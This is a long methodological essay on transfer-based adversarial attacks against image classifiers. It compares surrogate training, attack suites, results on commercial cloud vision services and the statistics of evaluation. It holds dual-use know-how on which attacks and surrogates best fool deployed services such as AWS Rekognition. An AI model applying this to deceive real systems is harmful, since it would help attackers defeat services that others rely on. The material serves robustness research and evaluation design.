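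TA-Bench does allow this comparison. Li and colleagues attacked specially trained ResNet-50 surrogates with both BIM and the combined attack. The table gives the average accuracy of the same nine targets.

| ResNet-50 surrogate | BIM, 8/255 | Combined, 8/255 | BIM, 16/255 | Combined, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 35.7% | 77.0% | 15.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 47.5% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 9.7% |
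| DRA | 48.6% | 51.1% | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| LGV | 74.8% | 31.8% | 52.8% | 10.9% |

At 8/255, adversarial training improves transfer by 40 points under BIM, and DRA improves it by 39. Under the combined attack, adversarial training makes transfer 7 points worse and DRA makes it 15 points worse. The ordinary surrogate leaves the targets with 35.7% accuracy under the combined attack, which is enough room for a large improvement, so neither reversal is a ceiling effect. Both reversals also appear on the 15 separate targets.

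This is the clearest evidence so far that a finding about surrogate training can depend on the attack. With the same budget, images and targets, changing the attack reverses the effect, which is large in one direction and substantial in the other. But the evidence comes from a single surrogate architecture, and the size of the reversal may differ for others.

The trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity could explain the reversal. The combined attack already gets some smoothing from its noise, resizing and momentum, so it gains less than BIM from the smoothness of an adversarially trained surrogate, but the surrogate's lower gradient similarity still reduces its transferability.

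Other results in TA-Bench show the limits of the reversal:

- At 16/255, adversarial training helps under both attacks, by 62 points under BIM and 6 under the combined attack.
- Against three adversarially trained targets at 8/255, it also helps under both, by 4 points under BIM and 8 under the combined attack.
- LGV helps under both attacks at both budgets. So does a method that samples surrogates around a fine-tuned network, tested at 8/255, which improves transfer by 24 points under BIM and 9 under the combined attack.

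The result at 16/255 is relevant to *Defense That Attacks*, which found an advantage for adversarially trained surrogates at that budget. TA-Bench suggests that repeating the study at 8/255 might remove or reverse the advantage.

### What follows from the weakness of BIM and PGD

A low transfer rate under BIM is weak evidence that a target is secure. In TransferAttack, HGD misclassifies 5.9% of BIM examples and 98.1% of OPS examples, while DiffPure misclassifies 8.7% and 88.9%. Zhao and colleagues also found DiffPure vulnerable to transferred examples, despite its reported robustness to attackers with full access.

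BIM is also an easy baseline for a new attack to beat. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the baseline for a collection of ten attacks because nothing in it is designed to improve transfer, and treats a higher transfer rate than BIM's as a sign of a better attack. FGSM, which takes only a single step, would count as better by that standard because it transfers at a higher rate than BIM in TransferAttack.

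A weak attack can still show correctly whether a training factor helps or hurts transfer, and a plain attack has no added component to obscure how the surrogate's own gradients transfer. But if BIM transfers poorly because it overfits the surrogate, any change that makes overfitting harder will look especially valuable under BIM, which fits the adversarial training results in TA-Bench.

At 8/255, adversarial training of the surrogate helped BIM but hurt a stronger attack. Other ways of smoothing the surrogate could have the same problem, though SAM and early stopping both kept their advantage when the attack used momentum. Running the combined attack on those surrogates at the same 8/255 setting would be a harder test.

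## Attacks on commercial cloud services

The benchmarks use models that anyone can download, but someone who attacks a commercial image service doesn't know its architecture, its training data or even its full list of labels. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on four such services (Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud).

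The object classification experiment used 200 ImageNet photographs, 20 from each of ten classes. An adversarial version of each was made with every combination, giving 36,000 images. The main analysis covers 18 ResNet surrogates, one for each combination of depth (18, 34 or 50 layers), pretraining (on ImageNet or none) and training images (ordinary, augmented or adversarial). With nine attacks and four services, these surrogates give 648 success rates. A second experiment, on recognising gender from faces, left out Google because it doesn't offer that function.

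### When a service counts as fooled

The services return several labels for each image, each with a confidence score. For a clean photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. This response isn't wrong, even though "Baseball" is third. The labels also differ from the surrogate's. For example, a service may use "gun" or "knife" where the surrogate uses "weapon".

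Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand, for each class and service, the labels that they would accept as correct. They ignored any label with a confidence below 50% on AWS and Google or below 10% on Baidu and Alibaba. They then calculated two rates, both over all the examples they sent:

- The misclassification rate is the share of examples for which the service returns no acceptable label for the true class.
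- The matching rate is the share for which it returns an acceptable label for the wrong class that the surrogate chose.

A response that contains both classes counts as matched but not as misclassified, so the matching rate can exceed the misclassification rate. Zhang and colleagues later saw a similar gap when they attacked AWS using Mao's code. With an ordinary surrogate at 8/255, their targeted attacks succeeded on 23.0% of images and untargeted attacks on 9.4%. The targeted rate stayed between 20% and 29% for every kind of surrogate training, which suggests that many of the matches would have occurred without an attack.

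Mao and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks do transfer to real systems, since the matching rate was significantly above zero on every service. This is weak evidence without the matching rate for clean images. The misclassification rate is also weak evidence without the corresponding rate for clean images.

### Nine attacks in one regression

The regression treats each success rate as a sum of separate contributions:

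$$\text{rate} = \beta_{\text{service}} + \beta_{\text{pretraining}} + \beta_{\text{training data}} + \beta_{\text{attack}} + \text{error}.$$

The table gives the attack coefficients as differences from UAP, in percentage points. UAP computes one perturbation for use on all images. Mao and colleagues removed the random start from PGD to make it directly comparable with FGSM, so "PGD" here is BIM.

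| Attack | Method | Misclassification | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LLC | One full step towards the label the surrogate finds least likely | +7.8 | −1.0 |
| FGSM | One full step away from the correct label | +7.3 | +2.1 |
| PGD | Ten-step version of FGSM | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| LLC | Iterative version of Step-LLC | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| UAP | One perturbation for all images | 0 | 0 |
| RFGSM | A random step, then a gradient step | 0.0 | +2.4 |
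| CW2 | Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 | −4.7 | −2.6 |
| BLB | An older optimiser of the same kind as Carlini-Wagner | −4.8 | −2.5 |
| DeepFool | Smallest step across the nearest boundary | −5.0 | +1.5 |

Averaged over the surrogates and services, the misclassification rate is about 21% for FGSM, 14% for PGD and 9% for CW2. Mao and colleagues conclude that single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones. The misclassification rates support this for FGSM against PGD and for Step-LLC against LLC, but RFGSM, which is also single-step, does no better than PGD. For matching, FGSM and PGD are level.

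They added the factors to the regression in stages. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in success rates that the factors account for, with a small penalty for each extra term.

| Factors included | Misclassification | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 0.644 | 0.379 |
| Also pretraining and training data | 0.653 | 0.425 |
| Also attack | 0.896 | 0.578 |
| Also depth | 0.896 | 0.577 |
| Also combinations of surrogate factors | 0.898 | 0.578 |

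The choice of attack explains about 24% of the variation in misclassification, while how the surrogate was trained explains about 1%. In the gender task, including the choice of attack raises adjusted R² from 0.210 to 0.546 for photographs of women and from 0.389 to 0.518 for photographs of men. Mao and colleagues advise attackers that choosing a suitable attack is the easiest way to improve their results.

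These shares depend on which options the study included. Almost all the variation between attacks comes from the two at the top of the table and the three at the bottom, while the four in the middle are within 0.3 points of each other. A study that used only those four would have found that the attack hardly mattered. None of the nine attacks has a component designed to improve transfer, so the study doesn't measure how much momentum or input transformations would add.

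Pretraining lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. Mao and colleagues see this as a problem for the idea that similar models share adversarial examples, because a more similar surrogate should improve both rates. The standard error for the misclassification result is 0.2 points, but that figure assumes the 648 rates are independent. They come from 18 trained networks and the same 200 photographs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

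### The missing interaction

The regression shows that the level of transfer depends on the attack. It doesn't test whether the effect of pretraining, augmentation or adversarial training also depends on the attack, because it has no interaction terms between the attack and these factors. It therefore assumes, for example, that pretraining changes the rate by the same amount under all nine attacks.

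Suppose pretraining raised misclassification by 3.6 points under three of the attacks and lowered it by 4.5 points under the other six. The average change would be −1.8 points, so the regression would give the same coefficient that Mao and colleagues published.

Their appendix says that if a coefficient stays the same when the regression gains another factor, any interaction between the two is weak. That rule doesn't work here. Every surrogate was paired with every attack on every service, and in such a balanced design the pretraining coefficient has to be the same with and without the attack terms, however strong the interaction. It is −0.018 in both cases. (After they add depth, the table gives −0.048, which is probably a misprint for the same reason.)

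The published figures leave room for an interaction between attack and surrogate training. The regression leaves about 10% of the variation in misclassification unexplained. By a rough calculation from the average rates, the random selection of the 200 photographs could account for at most two-thirds of that. The remainder is about 3% of the total variation, or three times what surrogate training explains. Much of it may come from services responding differently to the same attack, but the interaction could be as large as the average effect of training and still go unnoticed.

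FGSM's advantage over PGD varied with the surrogates. It was 7.0 points with the ResNets and 15.3 points with the VGG networks, which were analysed in a separate regression. Architecture may not be the only reason for the difference, because all the VGG surrogates were pretrained and fine-tuned on ordinary images, while the ResNets' training varied.

In the same regression, VGG-16 beat VGG-11 by 7.8 points, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11. Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of suitable depth outperforms shallower and deeper ones. But they apparently used only one trained copy per depth, so it is just as likely that this particular VGG-16 happened to be a good surrogate.

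Testing the interaction requires only the 648 individual rates. The test needs eight extra terms for pretraining, one for each attack other than the baseline, and sixteen more for the two special kinds of training data. Mao and colleagues link to a public repository of "Code & Results", though their appendix says it contains mostly the code for querying the services and analysing the responses. If the repository includes the rate for each combination, anyone could run the test without sending another image. Log odds would be the best scale, because the rates for the three weakest attacks may be close to the services' ordinary error rates.

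### Equal budgets, unequal perturbations

All the attacks with a fixed budget used ε = 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255. FGSM changes nearly every colour value by the full amount, which on a 512 × 512 image gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 89. Changing only half the values by 0.1 gives the same L-infinity norm but an L2 norm of about 63.

Mao and colleagues found that the L2 norm of a perturbation predicted transfer much better than its L-infinity norm. The L2 norm's correlation with the misclassification rate was above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the L-infinity norm. The two norms were correlated with each other at 0.51. After they removed the part of the L-infinity norm that the L2 norm predicts, the remainder had almost no correlation with misclassification (between −0.04 and −0.07 on the four services).

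This could explain most of the differences between the attacks. FGSM and Step-LLC, which change almost every value by the full budget, rank first. CW2, BLB and DeepFool, which are designed to find small perturbations, rank last. PGD ranks in between, and its steps can partly cancel out. RFGSM also fits this pattern, because its usual form uses half the budget for the random step, and the gradient step then cancels the random one on roughly half the values, which reduces the L2 length to about 63.

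To test the role of L2 length, Mao and colleagues tried perturbations that did not use the gradient. They changed each value by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, and drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. The misclassification rates were 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on AWS. The average was 29%, higher than the 21% for FGSM in the main experiment.

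The surrogate contributed to this by selecting the pattern. But if random patterns do better than FGSM, many of the errors at this budget probably come from general damage to the image. These errors would depend little on how the surrogate was trained.

Comparisons at equal ε therefore mix the effect of finding a better direction with the effect of using more of the perturbation budget. Adding L2 length to the regression wouldn't separate the two well, because the attack largely determines the length. Rescaling all the perturbations to the same L2 length before sending them would separate them, as long as they all still fit within the L-infinity limit.

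#### Settings behind the ranking

Mao and colleagues say their conclusions about attacks apply only to the settings they chose, because they couldn't afford to search for the best settings on paid services. They describe the perturbation budget as a stress test, since a person can already notice mild noise at ε = 0.1.

The main experiment ran Carlini-Wagner with κ at 0, but Ravikumar's examples had transferred better at a higher κ. Mao and colleagues found that higher values often made no difference on AWS and Baidu. With one surrogate, raising κ from 60 to 200 didn't improve the misclassification rate on AWS, and the attack now failed to produce about a quarter of the examples.

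They suggest that κ is a poor measure of confidence because it compares the surrogate's raw scores. Doubling all of these scores would double κ without changing any of the surrogate's decisions. The same κ may therefore represent quite different levels of confidence on two surrogates, which is a problem for any study that uses Carlini-Wagner to compare them. The gap between the two highest probabilities was a better guide to transfer, with an adjusted R² of 0.821 in a regression, compared with 0.653 for κ.

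### The conflict with laboratory results

Mao and colleagues report no strong correlation between transfer and either augmentation or adversarial training, though both had large effects in Zhang's laboratory experiments. Mao and colleagues also found no dominant surrogate architecture, whereas Su and colleagues had found that VGG networks did best.

To check whether the cloud services were the reason, Zhang and colleagues sent PGD examples from their ImageNette surrogates to three of the same four services. Each cell gives the untargeted success rate at 8/255, then at 16/255.

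| Surrogate training | AWS | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4%, 13.4% | 30.0%, 53.8% | 18.6%, 52.2% |
| Mixup | 8.6%, 10.8% | 20.4%, 39.6% | 12.4%, 33.8% |
| Cutmix | 8.0%, 10.8% | 19.4%, 35.0% | 12.4%, 29.2% |
| Label smoothing | 9.6%, 12.0% | 23.4%, 43.0% | 12.2%, 33.6% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 1 | 9.6%, 24.0% | 38.2%, 60.4% | 35.0%, 82.6% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 5 | 7.8%, 16.0% | 22.2%, 53.4% | 15.6%, 60.0% |

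Mixup and cutmix lowered transfer in every case, and the lighter adversarial training raised it, so how a surrogate is trained can greatly affect transfer to commercial services. Compared with standard training, the stronger adversarial training reduced transfer on all three services at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but at 16/255 it increased transfer on AWS and Alibaba and made almost no difference on Baidu.

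Part of the disagreement may be about the size of the effect. When Mao's regression includes the attack as a variable, adversarial training raises the misclassification rate by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.3. In the gender task, it lowers the two success rates by 2.1 and 1.6 points. Effects this small are easy to dismiss, and they are far smaller than Zhang's. One possible reason is that Zhang's cloud results are for PGD alone, while Mao's are averages over nine attacks, three of which may have transferred too rarely to show any effect.

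But the studies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the attack algorithm:

- **Type of augmentation.** Mao and colleagues rotated, flipped and distorted the images and changed their colours, but kept the labels. Zhang's most harmful augmentations all change the labels. Cutout, which doesn't, had much less effect both in the laboratory and on the services. On Baidu at 16/255, for example, it lowered the success rate only from 53.8% to 48.4%.
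- **Frozen layers.** For object classification, Mao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each pretrained network. Augmented or adversarial images therefore couldn't change the features of half the surrogates. The coefficients for ResNet-18 are consistent with this: augmentation raised misclassification by 1.4 points without pretraining and by nothing with it.
- **Strength of adversarial training.** Mao and colleagues used a single version. On the rise and fall that Zhang measured, it could lie near the point where the benefit and the harm cancel out.
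- **Perturbation budget.** Mao's budget was about 25/255. If random damage to the image caused many of the errors, it would have diluted any effect of surrogate training.

The type of augmentation and the frozen layers seem most important to me. Because of them, the two studies tested different things under the same names, so their augmentation results may not conflict.

To find out how much the attack contributes, researchers could run Mao's nine attacks on Zhang's surrogates at 8/255, 16/255 and 25/255. All the images would have to be sent to the services at about the same time, because the companies can replace their models at any time. For the same reason, success rates measured in 2022 and 2023 are weak evidence of how vulnerable these services are now.

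## Which attacks a study needs for the claim it makes

Running more attacks doesn't by itself justify a broader claim. The cloud study ran nine attacks, but none of them was a current transfer attack, so it can't support a claim about current transfer attacks. The table lists four claims a study might make about a training factor such as SAM or early stopping, from narrowest to broadest.

| "This factor raises transfer ..." | Least suite that supports the claim | Result that would refute it |
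|---|---|---|
| "under PGD at 8/255" | PGD at 8/255, with stated step count and step size | No gain when the same attack runs on newly trained surrogates |
| "under plain iterative attacks" | BIM and PGD, each with few and many steps, at two or more budgets | A clear loss under either attack at an ordinary setting |
| "under current transfer attacks" | One strong, converged attack from each relevant family, plus FGSM and BIM, at two or more budgets | A clear loss under one strong attack on several targets |
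| "whatever the attack" | No finite suite; only a proof that covers every permitted attack | A loss under any attack, including one built to cause it |

Every row also requires several trained copies of the surrogate and several targets. A study that has run only PGD at 8/255 can still report a sound finding, as long as its title and abstract limit the claim to that attack and perturbation size.

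Running both BIM and PGD supports only the claim about plain iterative attacks, because they differ only in their starting point. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends combining one of them with a different kind of attack instead. Even the claim about plain iterative attacks needs tests at more than one budget, because changing the budget alone can reverse a result.

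### Choosing the attacks

The six attack families in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues are a good starting list, but not all of them suit every study. In a study of how training affects a single surrogate, an ensemble attack adds little, and an attack that retrains the surrogate, such as DRA or LGV, changes the factor being studied. When a study makes a claim about target models, the surrogate is effectively part of the attack, so the study should use surrogates trained in different ways.

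Attacks from different families can still have a lot in common. By default, the benchmark builds its input-transformation, loss-function, model-related and ensemble attacks on MI-FGSM, so in a suite with one attack from each of these families, all four would use momentum. FGSM and BIM add variety because neither uses momentum, and a factor that changes the surrogate's curvature may affect FGSM quite differently from BIM.

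Each iterative attack should run until it converges. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. Their advice is for attackers with full access to the model, so two adjustments are necessary for transfer:

- The success rate in this check should come from separate target models set aside for tuning, because success on the surrogate levels off long before transfer does.
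- Carlini and colleagues treat an iterative attack that does worse than a single-step one as a likely sign of a bug. With transfer it is often a real result, as the benchmark scores for FGSM and BIM show.

The best number of attack steps may differ between two surrogates. Using the same number for both isolates the effect of training, while tuning each separately shows what a careful attacker could achieve. If the conclusions differ, the study should report both.

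The perturbation budgets should leave room for the transfer rate to rise or fall. Attacks differ so much in strength that one budget may be too small for BIM and too large for the strongest attack in the suite. A pilot run with one surrogate from each training condition can identify two budgets, at least one of which suits each attack. A claim about both targeted and untargeted attacks needs results for both.

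The number of attacks a study needs depends on how common exceptions to its finding are. If 40% of attacks reverse the finding, a study needs six randomly chosen attacks for a 95% chance of including at least one exception. If 20% do, it needs fourteen. Both figures optimistically assume that the attacks are unrelated and that there is no measurement noise.

### A worked design

Suppose that a study asks whether a new training method makes ResNet-50 a better surrogate. The researchers train five networks with the method and five without it, all from different random seeds, and attack them at two budgets with BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM, an input-transformation attack, a feature-level attack and FGSM. (PGD is there to show what a near-duplicate does to the results.) This gives

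$$2 \text{ conditions} \times 5 \text{ seeds} \times 6 \text{ attacks} \times 2 \text{ budgets} = 120 \text{ sets of examples}.$$

Testing every set on eight targets gives 960 transfer rates. With 1,000 images and an average of 100 gradients per image, making the examples takes 12 million gradient computations. Testing them takes fewer than a million forward passes, so adding a target takes much less compute than adding an attack.

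All the networks should classify the clean images correctly, and the targets should keep their usual preprocessing. Li and colleagues found that skipping resizing and cropping made the targets look more vulnerable. The targets' average accuracy under BIM was 86.2% without these steps and 87.8% with them.

#### The effect under each attack

At a given budget, let $R_{1,s,a}$ be the transfer rate of the surrogate trained with the method from seed $s$, under attack $a$, averaged over the eight targets. Let $R_{0,s,a}$ be the same for training without the method. The method's gain under attack $a$ is

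$$g_a = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} R_{1,s,a} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} R_{0,s,a}.$$

Each gain uses 80 transfer rates but only ten trained surrogates. The standard error therefore has to come from the variation between surrogates, because treating the 80 rates as independent would make it far too small. If the rates of surrogates trained the same way have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the gain is $4\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 2.5 points.

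#### The interaction

The interaction between two attacks $a$ and $b$ is $g_a - g_b$, which the cloud study's regression leaves out. Researchers can estimate it by subtracting each surrogate's rate under $b$ from its rate under $a$, then comparing the average of these differences across the two training conditions.

The interaction, which is the difference between the gains under two attacks, can be estimated more precisely than either gain. A surrogate that happens to do well under one attack will often do well under another, so subtracting one gain from the other removes much of this chance variation. If the rates under the two attacks have a correlation of 0.8 within each condition, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.6 points.

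A permutation test can check whether the interaction is larger than chance would produce. Ten surrogates can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. If the real division and its mirror image give the largest interaction, the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three seeds per condition, as in several of the experiments described earlier, there are only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. To test all six attacks at once, the researchers can use the variance of the six gains in place of a single difference. They should repeat the analysis on log odds to check whether a floor or ceiling produced the interaction.

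#### Rank agreement

With only two training methods, two attacks agree on the ranking if their gains have the same sign. With more methods, the researchers can rank the methods under each attack and calculate Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of attacks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $D_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. For example, if two attacks agree on four methods except for swapping the top two, ρ is 0.8.

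Correlating the two attacks' rankings of the ten individual surrogates gives a result that is easy to misread. Suppose that all five surrogates trained with the new method beat all five of the others under both attacks, and that the order within each group is random. The correlation would still average 0.76, because both attacks separate the two training methods. The gains already show that separation, and the correlation would not tell us whether the attacks rank the surrogates within each group similarly.

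### What six gains can show

Suppose that the study finds these gains at one of its budgets.

| Attack | Gain from the training method |
|---|---|
| BIM | +20 points |
| PGD | +18 |
| MI-FGSM | +12 |
| Input transformation | +3 |
| Feature-level | −2 |
| FGSM | +9 |

The mean gain is 10 points and the standard deviation of the gains is 8.5, so the standard error of the mean is $8.5/\sqrt{6}$, or about 3.5. With six values, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 1 to 19 points. A study that used only BIM and PGD would have estimated a gain of 19 points, almost twice the mean, and the close agreement between the two attacks would have made that estimate look reliable.

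The interval of 1 to 19 is for the average gain over attacks of this kind. The gain under one new attack is much less certain. A 95% prediction interval for it is

$$10 \pm 2.57 \times 8.5 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{6}},$$

or about −14 to 34 points. The study could therefore say that the method helps on average, but not that it will help under the next attack someone invents.

The study also hasn't shown that the method hurts any attack. The loss of 2 points under the feature-level attack could easily be noise, since the standard error is 2.5 points. But the method's effects under BIM and the feature-level attack differ by 22 points, far more than noise would explain, so the size of the effect clearly depends on the attack.

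The interval for the mean is open to a serious objection because its formula treats the six attacks as a random sample. Researchers choose attacks because they are well known, easy to run or successful in earlier papers, and many are modifications of BIM. It is also unclear what population they would be sampling from.

The objection is correct, and the interval can't be read as having an exact 95% chance of containing the truth. But a study that generalizes from one attack also extrapolates to an undefined population, and it has no estimate of the spread. The interval at least roughly indicates how much the mean depends on which attacks are in the suite.

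Changing the suite of attacks is another useful check. Leaving out one attack at a time gives mean gains between 8 and 12.4 points. BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, and the original interval excluded zero only because it counted them separately. Counting them as one attack with a gain of 19 lowers the mean to 8.2 and changes the interval to about −2 to 18.

The researchers could instead limit their conclusion to the six attacks they ran. The differences between attacks would then be part of the finding, and the uncertainty in the mean would come from the surrogates, targets and images. The interval of 1 to 19 doesn't fully cover that uncertainty, because all six attacks use the same ten surrogates. An unusually good set of training runs could raise all six gains without increasing the spread between them.

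### Average or worst case

An attacker who can choose between attacks needs the surrogate that does best with a single attack, which may not be the one with the best average. In TA-Bench at 8/255, the adversarially trained surrogate does better on average over BIM and the combined attack, leaving the targets with 45.3% accuracy compared with 61.8% for the ordinary surrogate. But the ordinary surrogate reduces the targets' accuracy to 35.7% with the combined attack, while the adversarially trained one gets it no lower than 43.0% with any attack.

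A stricter measure takes the worst case for each image separately. If $f(a(x))$ is 1 when the model correctly classifies image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the accuracy is

$$\text{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a} f(a(x)).$$

Per-image worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the suite. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this measure for evaluating defences, as do Carlini and colleagues. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one defence whose accuracy was 43.0% averaged over four attacks, but 20.4% under the strongest attack and 18.5% by the per-image worst case.

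For transfer, the per-image worst case describes an attacker who can submit several versions of an image and needs only one to work. An attacker with a single attempt and no feedback can't know which attack will succeed on which image. The measure also tends to rise with the number of attempts, so two attack suites should be compared only if they make the same number.

Carlini and colleagues say it isn't useful to report that defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another. That makes sense for choosing a defence, because the attacker will use whichever attack works. In a study of attack dependence, however, the difference between attacks is the finding, and reporting only the worst case would hide it.

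### When compute is short

FGSM, BIM and the combined attack from TA-Bench would be a reasonable choice for a study with enough compute for only three attacks. Together they take only 201 gradients per image if the two iterative attacks run for 100 steps each.

Adding close variants of an attack would help little. The three best combinations in Li and colleagues' search differed only in the type of momentum, and left average accuracies of 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%. Carlini and colleagues likewise prefer a short table of diverse, carefully tuned attacks to a very long one of similar attacks.

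A large suite of attacks also produces more reversals by chance. Six attacks, two budgets and eight targets give 96 comparisons. If the training method had no effect, about five would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, on average. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

In the invented results, the gains are 9 points under FGSM, 20 under BIM and 3 under the input-transformation attack. Their mean of 10.7 is close to the mean for all six attacks, and the three gains already differ widely. Testing only these three would not reveal the possible loss under the feature-level attack, so a claim based on them should name the three attacks.

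If the study still needs too much compute, cutting images is better than cutting seeds. Halving the images from 1,000 to 500 raises the sampling error of a 50% transfer rate only from 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points. If the seeds are cut from five to three, the permutation test can no longer reach the 5% level.

### Forty attacks on three networks

*Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (Idika and Akturk, 2021) is an early study that focused on the attack. Idika and Akturk ran 17 attacks, in 40 versions with different norms, on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The attacks included FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, as well as blurring, rotation and random noise. The surrogates and targets were LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-11.

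Idika and Akturk concluded that transfer depends strongly on the attack and on the norm that limits it. The L-infinity versions of BIM, FGSM and PGD caused the most errors. But they set the limit at 1.0 for every norm, which makes the comparison very unequal. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 1.0 lets the attack replace the whole image, while an L2 limit of 1.0 allows only a small change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the L-infinity limit permits a change with an L2 length of up to about 55.

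On 23 of the 500 images, every attack fooled every target, whichever surrogate produced the examples, so those images can't be used to compare attacks. Some may have been misclassified before any attack, since LeNet's accuracy on clean test images was only 67%. Even with fair budgets, testing forty attacks on three networks would provide little evidence about which kinds of model transfer well.

### AutoAttack as a fixed suite

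AutoAttack, which Zhang and colleagues used to check their PGD results, is the best-known fixed suite. Croce and Hein designed it because researchers often tested their defences with a badly tuned PGD and so overestimated how robust they were. Its settings are the same for every model, and its result is the worst case for each image.

Among 49 models from published defence papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13. Using several attacks also changed how defences ranked. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 69.6% accuracy under PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss but only 26.9% under the full suite, while another dropped only from 61.7% to 59.5%.

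Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and say it isn't the ultimate attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it on more than 120 defences. That paper replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked suite with an automatic search for combinations of attacks that succeed in few steps. A similar search could build a suite for testing transfer, but it would have to measure success on separate target models.

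#### Why AutoAttack doesn't settle transfer

AutoAttack is strong against the surrogate model it runs on, but its examples don't necessarily transfer to other models. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails to fool the surrogate, and once it succeeds, it doesn't go on to increase the surrogate's confidence in the wrong label.

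A test of SODEF, a defence that adds a layer based on a differential equation to an adversarially trained network, demonstrated the problem. Without the added layer, the network kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. When the same network served as the surrogate, SODEF kept 60.9% accuracy on the transferred AutoAttack examples, so the defence seemed to add seven percentage points. But most of those examples were clean images, because the surrogate had withstood the attack on them.

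Croce and colleagues then ran AutoAttack's version of PGD on every image with several losses, and kept increasing the loss after the surrogate was fooled. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the undefended network's. This attack made five versions of each image and needed only one to succeed, so the extra attempts may explain some of the difference. The pattern was the same with an L2 budget, where the undefended network's accuracy was 59.1% and SODEF's was 66.8% on transferred AutoAttack examples and 58.2% under the stronger transfer attack.

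AutoAttack is therefore a poor choice for comparing ordinary surrogates with strongly adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained surrogates resist it more often, so more of the images sent to the target are clean, which makes these surrogates look worse than they are. The lack of confident mistakes may also help explain why AutoAttack's examples transferred less well than PGD's in Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment, but it wouldn't explain why the two attacks did about equally well on ImageNette.

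### Claims about every attack

Taken literally, the claim that a training factor raises transfer "whatever the attack" is always false. An "attack" that leaves the image unchanged gains nothing from a better surrogate, and someone could design an attack to work badly on surrogates trained in a particular way. A sensible version would cover every attack a competent attacker might use, but nobody can list those in advance.

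A proof can cover every attack when the claim is about one target's accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% when no pixel changes by more than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so no other attack within that limit, transferred or not, could lower it by more than another 0.64 points. The guarantee holds only for the test images and that pixel limit, and it doesn't show how the network's training affects transfer.

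Without a proof, the best evidence for a claim comes from trying hard to refute it. Researchers who evaluate defences do this with adaptive attacks, which they design for each defence after studying how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen published defences and found a successful attack on each. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and the paper argues that this kind of evaluation can't be fully automated.

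A study of surrogate training could use the same approach. If adversarial training helps under BIM, the researchers could look for an attack that makes better use of ordinary surrogates, such as by smoothing their gradients. The combined attack in TA-Bench did this at 8/255, though it wasn't designed to. If the researchers found no such attack, that would be better evidence that adversarial training helps than results from five more variants of BIM.

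### The controls in "Shared Vulnerabilities"

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, proposes a stricter way to measure transfer. Its concern is that at 16/255 an image may be so distorted that many networks misclassify it, even if they have no weakness in common. The paper recommends four controls:

- untargeted attacks at the smaller budget of 4/255, as the main test
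- targeted attacks at 16/255, because general damage to an image is unlikely to produce one chosen label
- transfer between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture
- only images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack

The table shows some of the results with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged over three ordinary targets. BFA uses a different loss function, and AWT is a model-related attack.

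| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

The stricter tests greatly reduce transfer, but OPS remains the best attack in all three. These tests may be too strict for a study of training factors, because the average rate under PGD at 4/255 is so low that a large relative improvement would add only a few points. Targeted attacks at 4/255 almost never transferred, and the paper advises against using them as a main test.

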